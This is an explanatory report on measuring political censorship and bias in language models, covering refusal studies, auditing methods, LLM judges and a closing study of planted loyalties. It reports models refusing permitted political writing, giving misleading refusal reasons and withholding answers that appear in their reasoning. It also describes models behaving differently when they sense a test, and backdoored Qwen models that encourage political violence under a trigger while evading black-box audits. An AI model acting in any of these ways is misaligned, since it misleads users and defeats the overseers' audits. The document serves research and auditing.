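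Private requests are the hardest to detect. The three advocacy groups fear that vague rules make such requests more effective, because a company may comply with an official's suggestion to avoid an investigation. Researchers can't easily infer a request from a model's behaviour, and the Oversight Board could not tell whether government influence caused the refusals it found. Calvert reports that the board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, at every stage from training to use. The board also wants them to publish their policies on demands that conflict with human rights law.

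The America First Policy Institute, a conservative advocacy group, objects to hidden system prompts, which it argues can restrict topics and nudge a model's political framing. The FTC's proposal would pressure companies to disclose such a slant. But if a company had added the slant at an official's private request, users might learn about the slant without learning who had asked for it.

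## Do models built under different governments err differently?

If China's rules affect what models write, Chinese models should answer questions about Chinese politics differently from models built elsewhere. Several teams have measured such a difference. Its cause is harder to identify, because Chinese developers obey Chinese law but probably also train on more Chinese text and serve different customers.

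### Comparing whole models

Pan and Xu took their 145 questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They tested four Chinese models and five American ones. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

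The Chinese and American models differed less in accuracy. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, but the lowest rate among the Chinese models, about 8%, was within the range of the American models.

Pan and Xu then checked some explanations other than regulation. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did, but the language made much less difference than where the model came from. If Chinese developers built generally weaker or more cautious models, those models should also refuse harmless questions. Pan and Xu therefore examined separately 30 less sensitive topics, which people in China can look up on the search engine Baidu. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these topics.

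The 30 topics are good evidence against general caution as an explanation for the gap, but weaker evidence against training text as one. Censors target text about sensitive subjects, so a model trained on what remains would do worst on those subjects. Pan and Xu accept that training text may explain part of the gap and say that their study does not establish a causal link between regulation and refusals.

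The tested version of ChatGLM came out before China's rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This suggests that regulation may increase refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference.

All but two of the nine models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Ozerov (2026) tested models current in October 2026 for *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. Their behavior is consistent with companies following the Chinese standard's limit on unnecessary refusals, but Ozerov did not test that explanation.

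Current Chinese models don't always support the government's positions. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and described extensive documentation. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official Chinese positions.

Two other reports from autumn 2026 are less favourable. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen, which has been downloaded more than three billion times, does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

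### Changing only the country

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, show that comparisons between whole models can be fragile. They gave four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests, for example about manipulating elections, and 58 harmful non-political requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests.

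To see whether the difference could be chance, they tried all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models "Chinese" and the other four "American". About 24% of these labellings produced a difference at least as large as the real one. When they left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points, so the result depended on which American models they included.

Their main experiment instead compared each model with itself. Suppose the chance that a model refuses a request is

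a + b + g

where a is the model's general caution, b is how objectionable the request looks in any country, and g is the effect of the country named. Two models can differ in all three. But if one model gets the same request twice, once about China and once about Canada, a and b cancel out and only the difference in g remains. Real refusal rates may not add up so neatly, but this is why the design says more than a comparison of whole models.

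Liu and colleagues wrote 72 lawful, nonviolent requests on 18 political topics, such as pension reform and online speech. Each came in a version about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented place, which makes 216 in all. The versions differed only in the names of two cities and the government. The models refused at these rates in English:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
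|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi supplied a detailed plan when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked to do the same in Chinese cities, it refused and recommended official channels.

The Chinese models also refused more often when the user wanted to organise other people (59.7%) than when the user only wanted to write something alone (32.6%). Even when the user wanted to support the government, organising raised the refusal rate from 23.6% to 53.7%. For apolitical community activities, organising raised it by only 8 points. This resembles what King, Pan and Roberts found on Chinese social media, where censors mainly removed posts that could lead to collective action.

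But the models were stricter than those censors, who largely left criticism alone. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone. Yet when asked only to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled about 95% of them as not mobilising anyone. A company that is unsure what officials will punish has a reason to make its model refuse both criticism and calls to organise.

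When requests were in Chinese, the effect of organising was about the same, but the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank by 42 points. The models also evaded 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, for example by recommending official channels without refusing outright. An auditor who counts only refusals would therefore miss much of the effect in Chinese.

The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China. The difference in refusal rates between China and foreign democracies was 62.1 points for the Chinese models and 22.9 for the American ones, which leaves 39.2 points specific to the Chinese models. Part of the effect may therefore be caution about a country where organising a petition can be dangerous. Since the foreign countries were all democracies, the experiment can't show whether the Chinese models' extra refusals are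 specific to China's government or would extend to other countries where organising is dangerous.

### Western models and rulers who punish criticism

The Oversight Board studied ten models in March 2026, eight from American companies and two from DeepSeek. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it asked the models about a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole.

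The models received seven kinds of request, each five times. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify or satirise violence. The board sent all of them in English from Australia, so the users had no connection to the countries concerned.

The models refused to write critical material in 14% of cases for the places that permit criticism and 34% for those that restrict it. There was no significant difference for opinions or violence. The difference also varied greatly between models:

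| Model | Refusals, places that permit criticism | Refusals, places that restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

On this measure, the Chinese models were not unusual. The gap was larger for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick than for DeepSeek-R1. Two of Google's Gemini models also behaved very differently from each other, so neither the developer nor its country determines the result.

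Some models gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, sometimes on the grounds that it could not criticise "any other specific political leader". But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from outside Thailand.

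The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. It lists as possible causes biases in training data, the methods developers use to align their models, deliberate restrictions, and combinations of these. A model could learn from news reports that people go to prison for insulting the Thai king, and then treat every such insult as dangerous. Or a developer could train its model to avoid anything that might put a user at risk, without thinking of Thailand. A company could also be worried about its own legal liability or responding to government pressure. The board suspects that training text explains some of the weaker differences and that alignment explains the more consistent ones.

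Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan's authorities, compared with an average of 47.5% for the other four places that permit criticism. Taiwan's own laws can't explain this, because they strongly protect free speech. Pressure from Beijing is also a poor explanation, since China's government would be unlikely to object to a flyer against Taiwan's president. The models may instead treat anything related to the dispute over Taiwan as sensitive.

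The board picked the ten places for contrast, so they do not represent the world. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, it found that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, but the confidence interval was wide, from 2.75 to 27.

### Slant towards Western governments

The answers to the opinion questions provide some evidence of slant in the other direction. Together, the ten models were more likely to say that a user should support the authorities in places that permit criticism than in places that restrict it. When Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion, it never recommended supporting the authorities in the restrictive places, and it usually cited human rights. This difference is a slant only if the governments' records don't justify it.

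Yet the models were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. Of those answers, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for the places that permit criticism. The Oversight Board counted these answers as favourable to the government, although many were warnings to the user.

DeepSeek's models favoured China's government more often than the American models favoured their own. DeepSeek-V3 was favourable to China's authorities in all 60 of its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 in 84% of 56 answers. Grok 4 Fast, an American model, was favourable to the American authorities in 3% of 31 answers. The United States did not appear in the ten most favourable pairs of model and country, among pairs with at least 30 answers. Llama 4 Maverick's answers about the United Kingdom were favourable 43% of the time, and GPT-5 mini's answers about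 Taiwan 56% of the time.

These figures come only from models that gave an opinion, so they leave out many of the answers Claude would give. They also cover general approval rather than particular disputes, such as the reasons for an American war, where a slant might be stronger. They don't cover slant towards developers either, such as Grok's flattery of Elon Musk.

### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

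A model that writes out its reasoning allows a comparison within a single reply. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which China had censored at least one article. For each topic, they counted how many of its keywords appeared in the reasoning and in the answer, and calculated

relevance = (keywords in the answer / keywords in the reasoning) × 100

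DeepSeek's service returned an error or a blank reply for only 12 topics, or 1.9%. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained keywords but the answer contained none. A count of refusals would not have included these 72 topics, which were mostly criticisms of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action.

None of 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage and global warming, produced this result. But 20 is a small number. If the true rate for the comparison topics were also 11%, the chance of seeing no cases would still be

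(1 − 0.11)²⁰ ≈ 0.10

The relevance scores are better evidence because they use every answer and were significantly lower for the sensitive topics. But the comparison topics were unrelated to China, so sensitivity was not the only difference between the two sets of topics.

The keywords came from the question, so their presence in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning may show only that the model repeated the question, not that it had the information and withheld it. Qiu and colleagues therefore gave the reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answer with R1's. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "data" often appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. This test can miss anything that both models leave out, or that R1 already leaves out of its reasoning.

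### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, tests how often models agree with the Chinese Communist Party's claims. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. The absolute rates were fairly low, with DeepSeek V3.1 agreeing with misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

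The effect of language was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A buyer who tested it only in English would have seen little of this agreement. CAISI had expanded its questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the figures for the two models are not comparable.

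Kimi's results seem to conflict with Pan and Xu's finding that the language of a prompt mattered less than a model's country of origin. But Pan and Xu counted refusals, mostly in models from 2023, while CAISI counted how often Kimi agreed with official claims. Ozerov also found that language changed the answers of current Chinese models much more than those of American ones.

CAISI is an agency of the American government, which competes with China, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents censorship as a possible risk to national security. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a test of agreement with Chinese claims can find only slant towards China. An even-handed evaluation would also test every model on misleading claims by the American government.

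### Do political words worsen code?

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks with 121 variants of the system prompt, running each combination five times. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share of vulnerable programs rose from the baseline of 19% to 27.2%. This is more worrying than a slanted answer about Tibet, because a user could get insecure software without asking a political question.

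Each variant produced 50 × 5 = 250 programs. If the baseline also rests on 250 and all the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038

The observed difference of 0.082 is about 2.2 times as large. With 120 variants to compare with the baseline, chance alone would produce an increase of this size in one or two of them, so the Tibet figure proves little by itself. It would be fairly convincing if it were the only comparison. CrowdStrike's more general finding about Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet is stronger if it combines many variants.

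Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable. Its answers matched a human expert's on 91% of 85 programs, but political names in the code could have influenced its judgments and created a false difference.

CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur group. The site had a signup form, but its administrator's panel was open to everyone. The company repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, whereas a website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

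Refusals were easier to establish. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes DeepSeek-R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then answered only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's filters, so the refusals must have come from training.

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the effect on code security. A replication would be fairly easy because anyone can download the model. It should fix the list of political words in advance, include other controversial groups, and check the code with programs that search for known flaws as well as with a language model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The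 code finding would be an example if it holds up, since programming tests do not normally mention Tibet.

### Separating the possible causes

Regulation, training text and general caution lead to different predictions, which researchers could test.

| Cause | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Models change when the rules change | Compare Chinese and foreign models before and after a new rule |
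| Training text | The error is present before post-training | Test the pretrained model |
| General caution | Models refuse equally dangerous requests about other countries | Change the country, or move the protest somewhere safe |

To test the effect of a rule, researchers would have to allow for changes that affect all models. If C₁ and C₂ are the refusal rates of Chinese models before and after the rule, and F₁ and F₂ those of foreign models, the estimated effect is

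(C₂ − C₁) − (F₂ − F₁)

If refusals rise from 10% to 35% in Chinese models and from 1% to 3% in foreign ones, the estimate is 25 − 2 = 23 percentage points. Researchers could study the national standard that took effect in November 2025 this way, although companies may have complied early and changed their models in other ways at the same time.

Pan and Xu also cite the Chinese internet regulator's own report on a 2025 campaign as direct evidence that officials affect models. According to the report, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and two other companies improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The report shows that regulation changed what companies did, but not how much it changed their models' answers.

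Models built under the same government can differ in how often they censor answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3 10,030 questions that DeepSeek-R1 tended to censor. V3, which was released a month before R1 and used in its training, censored its answers much less often. DeepSeek built both models under the same national rules, so the rules alone can't explain the difference, and later training probably contributed. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose the questions based on R1's behaviour, and any other model would probably censor fewer of them.

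CrowdStrike's results also point to later training. It found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that began as Meta's Llama and was then trained on R1's answers. DeepSeek had no part in Llama's original training, so the smaller model probably acquired the problem from R1's answers and not from Chinese web text.

Missing knowledge also can't explain why the same model answers differently for different audiences. Ozerov added a system prompt saying that a company in a particular country was using the model. When the country was the United States, the models' answers generally became less favourable to China. The prompt gave them no new facts about China, so they must already have been able to answer differently. They could have learned to adapt to an audience from web text, post-training or both.

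Liu and colleagues could test for general caution by adding petitions in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia to their experiment. If Chinese models refused these as often as petitions in China, danger to the user would be a better explanation than bias toward Beijing. The Oversight Board's request for a flyer has a similar problem, because it sets the protest in the country whose government is being protested. Requesting a flyer for a protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government would remove most of the danger, so a refusal would be harder to defend on grounds of safety.

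Even these tests would not fully separate the effects of regulation from those of the training text. China's standard calls for companies to filter their data, so an error in a pretrained model could come from text that censors removed from the web or from text that the company removed to comply. To distinguish these, researchers would have to train two models on the same Chinese web text, one with the company's filter and one without.

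## Can testing from outside reveal such an error?

Journalists, customers and most regulators cannot see a model's weights or training records. They can only send requests and read the answers, which researchers call black-box testing. Pan and Xu used this method when they counted refusals, as did the Oversight Board when it requested protest flyers.

### What to compare an answer with

A single answer rarely shows a systematic error, so testers need something to compare it with. For example, they can repeatedly send pairs of prompts that differ only in one feature, such as the country or party named, using a separate conversation each time. Ideally, the people rating the answers don't know which prompt produced each one. If the answers differ consistently, the changed feature is the likely cause, provided nothing else changed with it.

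Such tests can also vary the language. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration and democracy. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten favourable texts, ten critical ones and ten under a neutral instruction. A classifier learned to tell the model's favourable texts from its critical ones, then placed the neutral texts on a scale between them. Because the model's own texts set both ends of the scale, the researchers didn't have to define the political centre.

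The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral texts fell, and the choice of model for 12%. Which language was more conservative depended on the topic. A different translation might also have changed the result, since replacing one word in a prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral texts more than half as far as changing the language did.

Testers can also give several models the same questions and look for a model whose answers differ from the rest. This won't reveal an error that all the models share. Amayuelas and colleagues could predict much of a model's pattern across languages and topics from the average of the other ten, with a correlation of 0.61.

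Checking answers against facts can still reveal a shared error. In September 2026 NewsGuard examined the sources that seven chatbots cited about American elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, but only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard could establish this from records of who runs the sites, without judging the politics of the answers. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sites, so it has an interest in the result.

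### Hiding what the user wants

A model may refuse a political request because the request could cause harm or because of its subject. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell these reasons apart. The researchers created 3,600 requests, half from tweets that the platform X had removed or withheld, and half from prompts about subjects sensitive in China, adapted to several countries. They first sent the model each request in full. They then used GPT-4o to extract the topic and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about it.

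The masked version keeps the topic but removes whatever the user wanted to do with it. A model that still refuses is probably avoiding the topic itself. If R is the refusal rate for the full requests and C the rate for the masked ones, the share of refusals that disappears is

S = 1 − C / R

| Model | Full requests refused | Masked requests refused | Share that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% |
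| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% |

The last model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size, almost never refused a masked request, so the training on R1's answers may have caused the difference.

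The refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B means little because it excludes the roughly 87% of the model's masked answers that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Only 3.45% of all its masked answers were refusals.

Yadav and colleagues also interpret the test in two ways. In their introduction, they treat a fall in refusals as a sign of censorship, but their scores count the refusals that remain. The scores make more sense, because a model that refuses to help with harm should stop refusing once the harmful request is removed. Still, some topics sound dangerous even without a harmful request, and a model can agree to answer questions about a topic and then refuse the actual question. The test also measures only refusals, so a model that answers every question with official talking points would pass.

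### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests about one country and 10% about another. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of prompts needed for each country is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the power. With 5% and 10%, this gives

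n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

Smaller differences need far more prompts. To tell 5% from 6%, the tester needs more than 8,000 per country.

Pairing reduces the number needed, because a model that refuses one version of a request often refuses the other too. If it refuses both versions in 4% of pairs, only the first in 1% and only the second in 6%, the refusal rates are again 5% and 10%, but about 220 pairs are enough.

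The prompts have to differ from one another, because a tester who repeats a single prompt may measure the effect of its wording very precisely but learn little about the subject. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of the variation in their neutral texts was between prompts with the same model, language and topic. This variation barely fell when they removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, so most of it came from how they had worded the request.

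The calculation also assumes that the tester knows where to look. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers an error, the chance of meeting it at least once in 10,000 random prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 300,000 prompts, and would then probably have one strange answer among hundreds of thousands of normal ones. It's much easier to find the error by guessing the trigger. CrowdStrike needed only 121 variants of a system prompt to look for an effect of political words on code, because it had chosen the words in advance.

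A model can pass a large test without an error and still give many wrong answers in use. If 10,000 random prompts produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At close to that rate, a service that gives 100 million answers a day could still get about 30,000 of them wrong.

### Who marks the answers?

Paying people to read tens of thousands of answers is expensive, so most large tests use another language model as the judge. This works badly when the judge shares the tested model's error. If both learned from web text that a government's own name for a policy is the neutral one, the judge will mark an answer that uses that name as neutral.

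Models used as judges also apply different standards of fair treatment. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models judge the same pairs of answers, one arguing for a position and one against it. Google's judge rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, and OpenAI's rated 97.2% even-handed. The researchers examined 12 of the disputed pairs and agreed with Google's judge on 11. For example, OpenAI's judge had accepted an answer that listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one. The third judge, from the Canadian company Cohere, rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did.

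Agreement between judges can look better than it is. Suppose two judges each call 90% of pairs even-handed, but choose them at random. They will still agree on

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of pairs. If they actually agree on 92%, they have covered only (92 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 56%, of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Amayuelas and colleagues made this correction and got between 20% and 61% for their three pairs of judges.

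A judge may also favour models from its own company. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used one Claude model to produce training examples and another to grade the results, and warns that the grader may have favoured the other model's style. Some judges also need sample left-leaning and right-leaning answers as reference points. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) found that some leading models refuse to write one of the two samples, or slant it the other way without saying so, which distorts the judge's scale.

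### Who does the model think is asking?

Most political tests use survey questions, which look like tests. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, examined whether this affects the answers. They gave six models 500 questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. Given only the questions, the models answered closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70% to 77% of them.

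The researchers then added one sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%.

One explanation is that the models already assumed they were talking to someone on the left. When asked to describe who was probably asking the questions, they named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. When asked on 30 of the questions which answer this person wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. But a model's account of its own assumptions is weak evidence. Another possible explanation is that the answers had less room to move left than right. Whatever the explanation, a test that gives a model no information about the user does not show what a conservative user would read.

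A model that behaves well only during tests is a more serious problem than one that adapts to an imagined researcher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limits of its safety assessment, including that the company's models may notice tests more often than it believes, and that some faults may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. Testers can reduce the problem by using requests from real conversations, as Waight and colleagues did with WildChat.

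Providers can also change a hosted model without telling anyone. The over-agreeable version of GPT-4o was available for about four days, so testing on one random day a month would have had roughly a 13% chance of catching it. The website Tracking AI, run by Maxim Lott, gives many chatbots a political quiz every day, which makes sudden changes visible. But a developer can train its model on a published quiz and leave its other answers unchanged, so testers should keep some of their questions secret.

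### How developers test for political bias

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish tests of their own models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. In each pair, users with opposing views asked for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay or a joke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It rated 94% of its own pairs of answers even-handed, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

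The comparison was not entirely equal, because the Claude models had a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic checked its judge against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a vague answer to one side as equal to a full answer to the other. Amayuelas and colleagues later noticed similar leniency in a newer OpenAI model. Anthropic released its prompts and instructions for judges, so others can repeat the test.

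OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, produced more bias.

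OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. This rate is low partly because most conversations are not about politics. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concern elections or voting. If ChatGPT's share is similar, an overall rate of 0.01% would be compatible with bias in about 2% of its answers about elections or voting.

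### What independent tests find

Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models in 16 languages, using their own prompts, Anthropic's instructions for judges and Google's judge. The models treated both sides equally in 85.5% of pairs. All of them did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. When they treated the sides unequally, they nearly always gave more help to the side arguing in favour.

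Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, replaced the judge with 7,434 Americans. They took 200 questions from Reddit about 20 disputed policies and had people on both sides of each policy rate the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. They call an answer neutral if no other answer could please one side more without pleasing the other less, and if, among the answers that meet this condition, it comes closest to pleasing both sides equally.

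The table compares these results for five companies. The tests used different models from each company, so small differences between columns mean little. Approval runs from 0 to 1.

| Company | Even-handed, Anthropic's test | Even-handed, 16 languages | Approval from liberal side | Approval from conservative side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 81.2% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 89% | 83.7% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
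| Google | 97% | 99.6% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| xAI | 96% | 89.9% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Meta | 66% | Not tested | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Google's 99.6% comes from a model that judged itself, although the other two judges rated its answers at least as highly.

Claude's high score on Anthropic's test is consistent with its greater popularity with liberals. Anthropic measured whether a model helps both sides when asked, while Stray and colleagues measured how people react when nobody has told the model which side to take. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean towards one in its ordinary answers.

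Equal approval from both sides is also not enough. Grok's answers pleased both sides almost equally, but neither side liked them much. When Stray and colleagues told GPT to write one paragraph for each side, approval was 0.69 from liberals and 0.68 from conservatives, so the lean in its ordinary answers was not due to an inability to write balanced ones. But approval doesn't measure accuracy, and a correct answer to a factual question may displease one side. The researchers chose disputes about values, which they think any definition of neutrality must address.

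The choice of questions can greatly change a test's result. In the *Washington Post* test reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the model behind ChatGPT answered almost every question with only left-leaning arguments. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports that GPT stood out for mostly neutral and balanced answers in a test covering 107 issues in Swedish politics and about 148,000 texts. The tasks, issues and country differed between the two tests, and the model versions may have too, so neither result shows how the model treats politics in general.

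Small tests can do little to confirm a developer's figures. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its newest models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site tested two of those models with 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and its judge rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. Even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate as low as 92%.

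### Searching for a planted loyalty

Political bias is relatively easy to test for because auditors know which parties to compare. A secret loyalty, which someone plants in a model to advance the interests of a particular person or organization, is harder to test for because the auditor may not know whose interests to look for. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much this lack of knowledge affects audits.

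Researchers trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. If a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them for that politician's benefit, the models were meant to encourage harmful acts such as political violence. They did so in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about another politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

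The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty with five black-box techniques, such as asking about it directly or writing the beginning of a confession for the model to continue. They varied what the auditor knew and collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
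| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also when this loyalty becomes active, but not whom it favours | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not when the loyalty becomes active | 0–17% |

The 17% represents five of the 30 answers the 7-billion-parameter model gave when asked directly. Thirty answers are too few to rule out a detection rate of nearly 10% in any one combination. But across the three models, none of the 1,350 answers at the first three levels of knowledge revealed the loyalty.

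Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. It could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals until they gave it both the politician and the conditions. The loyalty then appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of them. An auditor who didn't test the original could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had a planted loyalty.

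Substituting other politicians helps with this problem. When the auditor had full knowledge and used the five simpler techniques, the 7-billion-parameter model gave answers that fitted the planted loyalty 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. An auditor could in principle try every plausible name this way, but testing 500 people under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take a million conversations.

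Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted examples with ordinary conversations, drew 100 random transcripts from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each transcript from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

| Planted share of the data | Transcripts with the top rating | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

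Even one correct flag could start an investigation. But a sample of 100 transcripts should contain about 12 planted ones at the highest share and three at the lowest, so in both cases more than half of the planted transcripts probably did not receive the top rating. Two harmless transcripts did receive it in each case. At that rate, a developer checking 100,000 harmless conversations would have about 2,000 false alarms to investigate.

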